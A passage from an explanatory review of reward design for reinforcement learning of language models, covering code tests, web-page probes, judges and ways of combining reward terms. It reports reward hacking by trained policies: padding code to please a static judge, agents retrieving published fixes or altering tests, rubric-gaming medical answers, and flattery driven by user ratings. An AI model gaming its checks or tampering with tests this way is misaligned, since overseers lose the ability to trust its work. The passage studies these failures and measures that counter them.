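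Part of the dispute is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. If a base model finds a solution once in a million attempts, a test with 1,000 attempts will miss it about 99.9% of the time. Training that raises the success rate to 90% has created a new ability for any practical purpose, even though the base model could already produce the solution. Lucky guesses can also make a model appear able to solve a problem when it can't. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore require a valid chain of reasoning as well as a correct answer. By this stricter measure, the advantage of trained models is often larger.

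### Code that passes its tests

Tests don't measure many of the qualities that programmers look for in each other's code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organization METR, compared test results with the judgment of people who maintain software. The fixes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source projects and automated tests decide whether they succeeded. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models and 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

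The maintainers approved only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. Even after METR adjusted for this, the models' approval rates were on average 24 points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected fixes fell short on style or the project's standards, which the reward clearly leaves out. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem at all. Tests are supposed to detect those failures, so better tests could catch them without a separate reward for quality.

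The study doesn't show that rewarding passed tests made the code worse, because METR didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many fixes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models. METR also gave each model a single attempt with no feedback, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. All five models tested are now at least a year old.

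Insecure code is also hard to blame on reinforcement learning. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites the BaxBench benchmark, in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly. But the paper also cites a much earlier study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs generated by GitHub Copilot. Copilot then relied on a model trained to predict code, without a reward for passing tests, so insecure code was common before RLVR.

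A reward for security might still help, but there is little evidence for it. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) gave a small model a reward that was 60% for working code and 40% for code in which Bandit, a security scanner, found no problems. They tested each version on only 20 prompts. Bandit found no problems in any output, including the many that weren't valid Python, so the test couldn't show whether the security term had an effect. The best version passed at least one test on only one of the 20 prompts.

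Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to make model-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 (11%) measured any of these qualities besides the one they targeted. Nearly three in ten of the gains were reported without the effect on correctness.

Because of this gap, the published studies don't show how often training on one measure of code damages the others. If a study improves security and doesn't mention any harm to readability, readability may never have been checked. The unmeasured qualities didn't necessarily get worse, though, and the studies that did measure them may be unrepresentative, since researchers are more likely to check where they expect trouble.

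Kadam also compared ten techniques on four models with equal amounts of computation. The baseline was to generate several programs and pick one, mostly by how few warnings a code-analysis program gave it. Fine-tuning and repeatedly revising code to remove warnings each beat this baseline only on the number of warnings, and a judge model rated the revised code lower for every model. Across thirteen current models, however, the more capable ones generally wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. Better test performance and better quality can therefore go together, but those models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show the effect of the reward. Kadam, the review's only author, used language models to screen studies and extract their results, but checked each decision himself.

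### Gains and losses created by measurement

Tu and colleagues argue that measurement problems lead researchers to overstate many of the benefits of RLVR, though they don't think the method is ineffective. They say reports often fail to separate improvements in the policy from the effects of more attempts per problem, a greater willingness to answer, or test questions the model has already seen.

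The number of attempts can change which model looks better. In the example with ten problems, researchers who compared the trained model's pass@64 of 80% with the base model's pass@1 of 10% would report a gain of 70 points, although the base model does better when both get 64 attempts. Smaller differences, in the prompt or the method of averaging, also change scores. When Tu and colleagues ran two published models on the 2024 AIME problems under standard conditions, the results differed from the published scores by 7.9 and 6.1 points.

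The small experiment with answer tags had a similar problem. In a further run that rewarded the right number, accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities. When it always chose the most probable token, it solved 23 of 50 problems both before and after training.

A model that becomes more willing to answer can seem both better and worse. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. After training, it attempts all 100 and gets 38 right, including the same 30 as before. Its score has risen from 30 to 38, but its wrong answers have increased from 30 to 62. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts has fallen from 50% to 38%, although it has lost no knowledge. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

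To separate these effects, Tu and colleagues compared accuracy and calibration only on factual questions that every model of a given size had attempted.

| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy on shared questions | Questions not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.59 | 17.4% | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained with SFT | 0.64 | 17.5% | 76 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 0.60 | 17.1% | 63 |
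| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 27.5% | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.32 | 34.6% | 81 |

In the 32-billion-parameter models, nearly all of the drop in unattempted questions was already present after SFT on reasoning examples, so a model can become less likely to decline questions without any reinforcement learning of its own. However, the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been through reinforcement learning, so SFT may have copied a tendency that reinforcement learning first produced. DeepSeek-R1 attempted far more questions than DeepSeek-V3 but was also more accurate and better calibrated, which is evidence against a general rule that RLVR damages calibration.

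Contaminated benchmarks can also exaggerate a model's gains, because a model that has seen the test questions may remember the answers. Tu and colleagues recommend treating its score on such questions as a test of memory. Contamination can exaggerate losses too. When Kadam tested techniques for improving code quality, several lowered correctness by as much as 9.9 points on HumanEval+, an old benchmark that models have probably seen. None of the techniques changed correctness by more than the margin of error on programming contests held after the models' training data ended.

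## Running the output instead of looking at it

A test suite can grade a program because the task specifies what the program must return. If the task is to make a game about chemical bonds, one model may build it with buttons and another with sliders, so nobody can write down in advance what to press and what should happen. An executable probe operates whatever controls it finds and records what changes. It needs no expected result, so it works on almost any page, but unlike a test, it can't be used to check whether a change is correct.

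A judge reads or looks at the output without running it. In AI research, "probe" can also mean a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict something such as whether the model treats a statement as true. This kind of probe doesn't run the output either. If it is used as a reward, training could raise the score by changing the activations without improving the text, because the policy produces both.

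### How CogEvol's probe works

The probe in *CogEvol* opens each page in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and controls it with Playwright, a tool for automating browsers. It lists the page's buttons, sliders, menus, canvases and draggable items, then operates them. The developers required that the probe not credit a page for changes that would have happened anyway, or penalize a page for controls that the probe is too crude to use.

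Their first version failed the first requirement. It compared the page's visible text and layout before and after each action, and counted any difference as a response. This works for an ordinary form. But a physics simulation usually draws on a canvas, whose contents don't appear in the page's text, and the text around the canvas often changes on a timer. A simulation that ignored all its controls could pass because the clock shown on the page had changed.

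In the current version, the probe logs the type, coordinates and color of each drawing operation on a canvas as a signature. It counts a control as having responded if using it produces new signatures. Animations produce new signatures without any input, so the probe first leaves the page alone for a fixed interval and later counts only what exceeds that baseline. Three-dimensional scenes use a different drawing system that doesn't produce these signatures, so the probe compares samples of the rendered image before and after an action, and checks that the scene isn't frozen.

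Many simulations show an empty canvas until someone presses start, and many diagrams show only the first of several steps. The probe deals with these controls first, and only then takes the screenshot for the judges. In outline:

```
open the page and begin logging its drawing
press any start button
advance any step-by-step display to its last stage
take the screenshot for the judges
leave the page alone for a fixed interval and record the baseline
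for each remaining control:
    if it needs a targeted drag or an ordered gesture, leave it out
    otherwise operate it and record any change beyond the baseline
score = average of the signals, weighted by coverage
```

*CogEvol* doesn't specify whether the baseline is taken before or after the start button is pressed. It should be taken after, as it is here. Otherwise an animation started by the button would count as a response to the next control the probe operates.

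Take a pendulum simulation that produces 120 new signatures while the probe leaves it alone. With invented numbers, and intervals of the same length, the probe might record:

| Control | New signatures | Beyond the baseline | Responded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length slider | 310 | 190 | yes |
| Gravity slider | 295 | 175 | yes |
| Mass slider | 118 | 0 | no |
| Reset button | 160 | 40 | yes |
| Draggable weight | not operated | | left out |

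The probe operated four controls, and three responded, a rate of 0.75. If the page also displayed a running clock, the first version would have counted all four as responding.

The final score combines four signals: how many controls have code waiting for input, how much new drawing appeared, what share of controls responded, and whether any 3D scene reacted. *CogEvol* describes the result as a coverage-weighted mean but gives no formula. Suppose each signal is weighted by the number of controls it covers. The first signal covers all five controls and scores 1. The second and third each cover four controls and score 0.75, and the fourth covers none. The page's score is then (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.75) / 13, or about 0.85.

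The mass slider may not be a fault, because a pendulum's period doesn't depend on its mass, and a slider that leaves the swing unchanged could be meant to show that. But a gravity slider wired backwards, so that stronger gravity slowed the pendulum, would get full credit.

### The cost of operating a page

CogEvol's training loop scores 64 pages at a time and can't continue until the last score arrives. The developers allowed 120 seconds for each batch. In their timing tests, a batch took about 55 seconds for pages by the 4-billion-parameter base model and 81 seconds for those by the 27-billion-parameter one. Opening and operating a page took less time than judging it. It averaged 7.5 seconds for the smaller model's pages and 13 seconds for the larger model's, while the judges' main calls took 33 to 38 seconds and 60 to 63 seconds, respectively.

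A more capable alternative is a web agent, a model that repeatedly looks at the page and chooses its next action. It could play the drag-and-drop games that CogEvol's probe has to skip, but the developers considered general web agents too slow, at five minutes to tens of minutes per page.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, trained with an agent anyway, in a method they call WebCatalyst. They limited the agent to eight actions per page. Evaluating the 80 pages of one training step cost about $0.34 per page and took about 40 minutes, partly because their model provider accepted only 50 requests a minute. At that speed and price, evaluation for CogEvol's 250 rounds would have taken about 133 hours instead of roughly four, and cost about $5,400. An agent is much slower than a scripted probe, but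 a company could afford one for a training run of this size.

### Agreement with human ratings

CogEvol checks its reward against ratings of 128 pages, eight from each of two models for each of eight requests. The ratings run from 0 to 5 and cover design, working interactions, teaching relevance and scientific correctness together. CogEvol compares them with the judges' scores alone and with the full reward, which adds the probe, checks of how the page looks on tablets and phones, and the hard-fail gate. It makes both comparisons for two candidate judge models and for the old and new versions of the judges' instructions.

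| Judge model | Instructions | Rank correlation, judges alone | Rank correlation, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | old | 0.672 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | new | 0.741 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | old | 0.687 | 0.713 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | new | 0.716 | 0.773 |

The developers chose Qwen3.8-27B with the new instructions. In that setup, the additions raised the correlation by only 0.008, which could easily be chance in a sample of 128 pages. But the additions helped in all four comparisons, and they raised the correlation by 0.057 with the other judge model.

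The linear correlation, which depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order, fell from 0.715 to 0.675 for the chosen judge. The developers attribute most of the drop to the gate, which gave 18 pages a zero. The rater gave 13 of them some credit, but the average was only 0.32 out of 5, so the rater's scores on these pages were close to the gate's.

A small average gain can still matter a great deal once training starts. Correlation measures agreement only on the sampled pages, and optimization can make pages that the reward overrates far more common than they were in the sample. Suppose that one page in 1,000 looks excellent but doesn't work. A sample of 128 would contain no such page 88% of the time, and a reward that catches the fault would then agree with people no better than one that misses it. But in the earlier example with three kinds of page, strong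 optimization raised broken pages from 0.1% of the output to 98%. To judge whether a probe is worth running, developers should therefore also have people rate pages from late in training, especially the highest-scoring ones.

### Why a judge that reads code can reward length

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes two judges for web pages. The static judge checks screenshots and source code against a checklist that averages 25.9 items per task. More than a third of the items are about whether features work, which the judge has to infer from the code.

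The team compared this judge with people on 671 tasks and eight models. The judge's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.810 or 0.905, depending on which model was used as the judge. On individual pairs of pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If a tie counts as a third possible verdict, random guessing would agree with people about 33% of the time.

Both results can be true because a ranking of models averages over hundreds of tasks, so mistakes on single pages tend to cancel out. GRPO compares a handful of pages written for the same prompt, so agreement on single pages matters more when choosing a reward. The judge that ranked the models better agreed with people less often on pairs, so a developer who looked only at the rankings might choose the worse reward.

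When the team used static judges as the reward, the policy wrote longer and longer stylesheets and scripts, which raised its scores. This probably happened because code for a feature can look convincing even when the feature doesn't work, so more code appears to satisfy more of the checklist.

The interactive judge works in three stages. A model first examines the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, scrolls and key presses. A browser carries them out and records the screen, changes to the page and error messages. A judge model then scores frames from the recording, along with the source code, against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once avoids the repeated model calls that make an agent slow. But a fixed plan can't adapt to what happens, so it works better for testing a menu than a game where each move depends on the last.

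Training with the interactive judge as the reward produced higher test scores than training with the static ones, and output length stayed stable. The interactive judge still receives the source code, so verbose code might influence it too, but the recording lets it check what the code does. The team also used it to pick the best of four pages for each prompt, then fine-tuned an intermediate model on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team didn't report the same test with a static judge, so any sensible way of picking the best of four may have produced some of the gain.

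The correlations with human ratings above are for the static judge, but Wang and colleagues compare the two approaches more directly. They used more than 70 pages written for ten prompts, then rated them by hand without knowing which model had written each page. The scores from a judge that received only the source code correlated with these ratings at 0.07. Adding screenshots and a rubric for each task raised this to 0.31. Agents that operated the pages reached 0.61, 0.81 and 0.84, depending on the model. The sample is small, and the agents and the code-reading judge used different models, but the gap is wide enough to favor running the page.

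### Rewarding interaction can spoil appearance

Adding interaction to a reward doesn't guarantee that pages will keep looking good. In WebCatalyst, one model operates the page, another scores what happened after each action, and a third combines those scores into a mark from 0 to 100. Aesthetics and visual stability each carry 15% of the weight. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on this mark, mostly with requests for small games, then added further components. They tested the models on 156 other requests for small games and on a benchmark of ordinary websites.

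| Training | Looks of games | Function of games | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 | 48.8 |
| Agent's mark only | 71.3 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| With reference image | 82.3 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| With reference image and traced credit | 87.5 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

When the agent's score was the only reward, the games worked better but scored ten points lower on appearance. According to Wang and colleagues, the policy had simplified the visuals and left out features while keeping a few interactions that were easy to verify, and the judge failed to detect the loss. The reverse happened to CogEvol's games, where a reward for appearance damaged function. The agent's score did include appearance, so the reward did not strictly leave it out, but the judge's appearance scores probably fell too little in response to the simpler visuals to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The website benchmark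 would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy there went up.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a page for each request before training. During training, a judge compares the best screenshot of the policy's page with the best screenshot of that reference, and returns a penalty D between 0 and 100. The penalty is zero if the policy's page looks at least as good. If M is the agent's mark, the reward is

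R = (M − D) / 100

Suppose a plain page gets a mark of 70 and a more elaborate one gets 65. If only the plain page gets a penalty, of 25, their rewards are 0.45 and 0.65, so training now favors the elaborate page.

The penalty restored the games' looks but lost about half of the gain in function. The last component recovered that loss. It traces which parts of the page's code ran during successful actions and gives the tokens in those parts a larger share of the credit. It is less clear why this also raised the score for looks by five points. Each row appears to come from a single training run, so small differences may be noise, but the ten-point fall is less likely to be.

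Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *WebUIProof*, a benchmark of interactive web pages. They found that training on interaction tests alone tends to produce minimal pages that work, while training on visual scores alone improves looks without ensuring that the page works. They therefore reward both interaction and appearance, along with whether the page builds and runs.

Their results also show that a reward for looks can improve function considerably. After SFT, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.1% on the benchmark's interaction tests for general web pages. Training with a reward based only on screenshots raised this to 38.8%, mainly because the share of pages that failed to build or display fell from 56% to 41%. The covariance rule predicts this improvement because a page that fails to build also scores poorly on looks, unlike CogEvol's broken games, which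 looked finished.

The run with the combined reward reached 41.8%, but the extra three points are hard to attribute to interaction tests because that run also used two sampling methods. One varied how randomly the policy wrote, and the other discarded obviously invalid pages early. Without them, the combined reward reached 32.1%, less than the run trained on screenshots.

### Wrong failures and wrong passes

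CogEvol's developers also ran generated pages when they selected examples for SFT, but their first check rejected many good ones. It detected controls only by identifiers typical of sliders, although valid simulations also use menus and checkboxes. The developers audited the rejected pages and restored 4,412, a fifth of the 21,973 they eventually accepted. The same check had helped flag 25,475 pages from an earlier model as failures, so some of those pages probably worked too.

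Agents also make mistakes of this kind. Tsai and colleagues compared their agent's verdicts (full, partial or no completion) with human ones on 100 pages. Agreement rose from 80% with a limit of five steps to 87% with fifteen, because the agent no longer ran out of steps. In most of the remaining disagreements, the agent had failed to find the element it was supposed to use.

When a probe wrongly fails a working page, a data filter loses a good example, but a reward steers the policy away from that design. If a probe recognized only sliders, the policy would learn to use sliders everywhere. The pages would become less varied but might still work. Wrongly passing a broken page is usually worse, because it makes broken pages more common. These mistakes have the most influence on hard prompts. If one page in a group of eight passes by mistake and the other seven correctly fail, GRPO rewards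 the broken page as strongly as it would reward a single correct one.

CogEvol's probe is designed to let some broken pages pass rather than fail working ones. It doesn't test drag-and-drop controls, so a policy could in principle earn a good score with a dragging game that doesn't work. *CogEvol* reports no such drift. But when the developers ran a similar probe on the finished model's 127 EE-Eval pages, it found standard controls on only 118. All 118 pages responded, and the other nine had no controls the probe could test.

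Tsai and colleagues' data are weak evidence that training can exploit an agent's errors. On a few pages, either the agent or the human saw full completion while the other saw none. This happened on 1 and 3 pages out of 100 for two models that had not trained on the agent's tests, and on 5 for the model that had trained on such tests. Differences this small could be chance, and the figures don't show how many of these pages the agent wrongly passed.

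*The Verification Horizon* has much stronger evidence from programming tasks, where tests run the code and the code really does pass. The tests leave out how the agent arrived at it. Some agents searched for the published fix or altered the tests. The Qwen team trained a model with and without a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, web access and edits, and penalized shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

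| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor looks almost eight points better when judged by test results alone. The monitor supplied both the penalty and the final measurement, so some shortcuts may have survived in forms it didn't detect. The team reduced this risk by reviewing new attempts throughout training and adding the shortcuts they found.

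The team's data on shortcuts during training also fit the covariance rule. Attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so a reward for passing would encourage retrieval. Attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed only 41% of the time, so the same reward would discourage tampering, at least until the policy got better at tampering.

### What still needs judgment

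A program can confirm that a page loads, that its buttons do something and that a game begins when someone presses start. It can also score pages consistently. When CogEvol's developers scored the same 500 pages three times, the interactivity score was identical all three times for 93% of pages, while the judge's mark for scientific correctness was identical for only 56%.

A program could catch some scientific errors. Making a pendulum four times as long should double its period for small swings, so a program could change the length and time the swing. But someone would have to supply the right relationship for each topic and a way to read the values from any page a model might write, which would turn the probe into a test with an expected answer. CogEvol suggests a lighter alternative for future work, a small agent that reads the labels on the controls and checks whether the resulting change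 makes sense. Such an agent could notice that the gravity slider works backwards, but its verdict would again be a model's judgment.

Teaching value is harder still, because it depends on what the student learns. A page can respond to every click and obey the laws of physics without helping anyone understand them. *CogEvol* leaves this quality to a judge and reports no tests of students before and after they use the pages. Such tests would measure teaching value directly. They would be far too slow for a reward, but could serve as a held-out measure for a few finished models.

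## Combining several measurements into one reward

After a probe measures whether a page responds, developers have to combine the result with the judges' scores. CogEvol's page reward is 1 minus the weighted average of five defect scores, each ranging from 0 (no fault) to 1.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.4 |
| Content | 0.3 |
| Tablet view | 0.1 |
| Phone view | 0.1 |
| Interactivity | 0.3 |

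The weights add up to 1.2, so interactivity makes up a quarter of the total. A page that is flawless in every other way but doesn't respond to clicks would score 0.75. The reward now includes interactivity, but a policy can still give it up if gains in the other terms outweigh the loss.

### When a broken page outscores a working one

Let w be interactivity's share of the total weight, and let q be a page's average score on everything else, from 0 to 1. A page that works perfectly scores (1 − w)q₁ + w, and a dead page scores (1 − w)q₂. The dead page therefore wins when

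q₂ − q₁ > w / (1 − w)

When w is 0.25, the right-hand side is one third. A plain page that works, with a q of 0.55, scores 0.66, while an attractive page that doesn't work, with a q of 0.95, scores 0.71. Interactivity would need at least half of the weight to ensure that a broken page never outscores a working one.

A smaller weight on interactivity can still be enough, depending on how good the policy can make working pages look. In the earlier example with three kinds of page, the best working pages scored 0.8 for looks and the broken ones 1.0. With a quarter of the weight on interactivity and the rest on looks, the share of working pages dips from 90% to about 88% at λ = 5, then rises to 96% at λ = 20. When looks were the whole reward, the share had fallen to 30% by λ = 10. But if the best working pages had scored only 0.6 for looks, the gap of 0.4 would exceed the one third that this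 weighting can offset, and strong optimization would drive the share of working pages to zero.

The same arithmetic applies to CogEvol's slide stage, where the reward was 0.6 times a judge's rating of content plus 0.4 times a score from layout rules. While those rules were faulty, the content rating rose by 0.46 points and the layout rating fell by 0.31. Even if the rules had tracked the layout rating exactly, this exchange would have raised the reward by 0.6 × 0.46 − 0.4 × 0.31, or about 0.15. Both ratings rose after the rules were fixed, presumably because the policy could write slides that were better in both ways, and those scored higher still. Accurate rules increased the reward for improving both, but the weighted sum still allowed a large enough gain in content to outweigh a loss in layout.

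### Gates, products and joint criteria

A hard-fail gate does rule it out, at least for the worst failures. CogEvol's gate sets the reward to zero in four cases:

- None of the controls that the probe operated had any effect.
- A simulation's canvas is still blank after the probe presses start.
- The canvas is blank on a tablet or phone.
- A game has only one control the probe can operate, and it never changes anything, as on a title screen with a dead start button.

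*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) similarly advises gating a reward with several terms on correctness once a policy has learned to exploit it.

Developers can also multiply the scores, or give credit only if every score reaches a set level. The table compares these rules on four invented pages. In the sums, interactivity again gets a quarter of the weight.

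| Page | Other terms | Interactivity | Weighted sum | Sum with gate | Product | Both at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, dead | 0.95 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attractive, nearly dead | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Attractive, half working | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Plain, working | 0.55 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1 |

The second row shows the gate's main weakness. A page on which only one control in twenty responds passes the gate and outscores the plain page on which everything works. The product prevents this, because a score near zero pulls the whole reward down. But products shrink quickly as terms are added (five scores of 0.8 give 0.33), and a mistake in any one score distorts the entire reward. The last rule also keeps the mostly broken page from outscoring the working one, but it gives the policy no reason to improve a page that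 has already passed.

Gates have drawbacks too. CogEvol's human rater gave some credit to 13 of the 18 pages that the gate set to zero. The developers accept this disagreement because partial credit for dead pages would teach the policy to write more of them. A gate also makes the probe's errors more harmful, since a working page that the probe wrongly reports as dead loses its whole score instead of a quarter of it.

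With the gate, the policy also learns nothing from a group in which every output fails, because all the rewards are zero. The gate gave a zero to 18 of the 128 rated pages, or about 14%. If failures were independent, a group of eight would almost never fail entirely at that rate, but 43% of groups would at a failure rate of 90%, and 92% would at 99%. A gate therefore suits a policy that already passes fairly often. A weaker policy needs SFT first, or a reward that scores a nearly working page above an empty one.

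### The same criteria, combined differently

A rubric can have dozens of criteria, which gives a policy many more ways to make up for missing an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which some runs changed only how the reward combined the criteria, not their wording. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, using three random seeds for each reward.

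The HealthBench evaluation measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A judge model not used in training graded both.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
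| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, scored together as one list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model gave answers that covered more of what the rubrics listed but were much less appropriate. It wrote 10,900 characters in response to a question about a baby with a fever, and the answer failed both of the physicians' criteria.

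Protocol-level rubrics are the researchers' own method. Before training, a model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, which names a mistake that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives each group one verdict, which carries the combined weight of the group's criteria.

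Grouping changes how much each criterion adds to the reward. If a group has three independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting one raises the expected reward in proportion to the group's weight times the chance that the other two are met. That chance is 0.81 if each of the other two is met 90% of the time, but 0.04 if each is met 20% of the time. An easy addition to an answer that misses the main point therefore earns almost nothing, whereas under a weighted sum it earns its full weight.

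The researchers checked this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning one more concrete item, without discussing it, raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points and lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the weighted-sum reward by only 0.9 points. With protocol-level rubrics, the same deletion lowered it by 2.2 points, which is still small given that paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point.

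Several other changes failed to restore appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, and reweighting the criteria left it at 25.3. A KL penalty restored it only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning much. SFT on RubricHub's example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the prompts and subject matter don't explain the fall.

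These comparisons give good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the decline. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues blamed for a similar decline, may explain much of the remaining loss. The group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward. Under protocol-level rubrics, answers grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters.

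It is less clear whether requiring criteria to hold together helped. Giving partial credit for each group reached 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit, and scoring the whole list at once did equally well. In every version, the judge reads several criteria together and gives one verdict, so some of the benefit may come from judging more of the answer as a whole. Putting all the criteria into one group kept appropriateness at 36.9 but lowered coverage to 33.5. About two thirds of the groups of sampled answers then received identical rewards, which provide no training signal for GRPO.

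The effect also depends on the subject. In science, regrouping or rescoring the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while protocol-level rubrics, which also reworded the criteria, recovered 7.5. In creative and practical writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the ordinary weighted sum.

### How a term loses its influence

A term affects GRPO's updates only if its scores differ within a group. Under its original instructions, CogEvol's judge gave 91% of one model's pages the top mark for scientific correctness. If marks were independent, all eight pages in a group would get the top mark 47% of the time, and in those groups the term would have no effect, whatever its weight. Under the new instructions, 3% of pages got a 5 and about 62% got a 4. On the same assumption, all eight pages would get a 4 only about 2% of the time. Pages written for the same prompt resemble one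 another, so ties are probably more common than these estimates.

Terms that do vary can still have very unequal influence. Suppose a reward is the plain average of a score for looks and a score for accuracy:

| Output | Looks | Accuracy | Reward | Advantage | Average of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −1.39 | −0.17 |
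| C | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.28 | +0.28 |

The two more accurate outputs, B and D, get negative advantages. Looks have a standard deviation of 0.22 and accuracy only 0.05, so looks have about four and a half times as much influence despite the equal weights. The last column combines the scores after standardizing each one within the group, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The two terms then have equal influence, and D ranks first. But standardizing also gives trivial differences, including random noise from a judge, as much influence as meaningful ones.

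A gate can greatly reduce the effect of the other terms in the same way. If seven working pages have evenly spaced rewards from 0.60 to 0.70, and an eighth page is dead and gets a zero, the advantages of the best and worst working pages differ by 0.46, compared with 3.0 without the dead page. The policy will learn mainly to avoid dead pages at first, and will improve how pages look more slowly until dead pages become rare. This is usually the right order, but adding a gate also changes the effective strength of every other term.

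### When an added term does harm

Adding a term to the reward can make the policy worse even when developers prevent one term from compensating for another. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator access on test Linux machines, starting from an ordinary account. The basic reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. One variant added a bonus of up to 1 for succeeding in fewer rounds of interaction, and another added up to 0.1 for using less computing time. Only successful attempts could earn a bonus, so every success outscored every failure.

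The table gives the success rate within 20 rounds on machines kept out of training.

| Reward | At the selected checkpoint | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 90% | 75% |
| With time bonus | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 87% | 79% |

By the end of training, the round bonus had lowered success by eight points, both with and without the time bonus. Normann and colleagues suggest that it trained the model to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. This saves rounds on machines like those in training but fails more often on new ones. The bonus probably also gained influence as training went on, because once every attempt in a group succeeds, only speed separates their scores.

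With 100 test runs per checkpoint, either eight-point difference could be due to chance on its own, but the two combined are about two standard errors from zero. The round bonus could also be ten times as large as the time bonus, so the results don't show that counting rounds is worse than measuring time. Developers who stopped at the best checkpoint would have avoided the decline.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, added terms to a test-based reward for two models that write programs by gradually filling in masked text. The extra terms checked that the output contained code, that the code parsed, that a code-analysis program found few faults, and that it resembled a reference solution. These are some of the scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

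| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Format only | 14.0 | 8.1 |
| Tests and format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format and parsing | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| All five terms | 9.9 | 11.1 |

Every combination Ouyang and colleagues tried lowered DiffuCoder's score, to between 8.4 and 10.8, and raised Dream-Coder's. They suggest that easier reward terms can distract a model that is already learning from tests, but give a model something to learn from when nearly all its programs fail. In their training curves, the format and parsing scores quickly approached their maximum while the test score stayed low, so the total reward rose without much improvement in the programs.

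That explanation fits the general pattern but doesn't easily account for one result. Rewarding format alone and rewarding test results alone gave DiffuCoder nearly the same score, but rewarding both gave a much lower one. Once outputs all get the maximum format score, that score no longer distinguishes between them, so it can't keep pulling the policy away from correct code. The damage may have happened early in training, or the runs may vary a lot. Ouyang and colleagues used only one random seed, so their results can't show which.

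According to Lambert, an added reward from users' ratings outweighed the main rewards in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Suppose the main rewards score a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a candid one, and users' ratings score it 0.3 higher. The total now favors the flattering answer by 0.1, even though the main rewards are as accurate as before and keep the same weight.

### Training for the worst case

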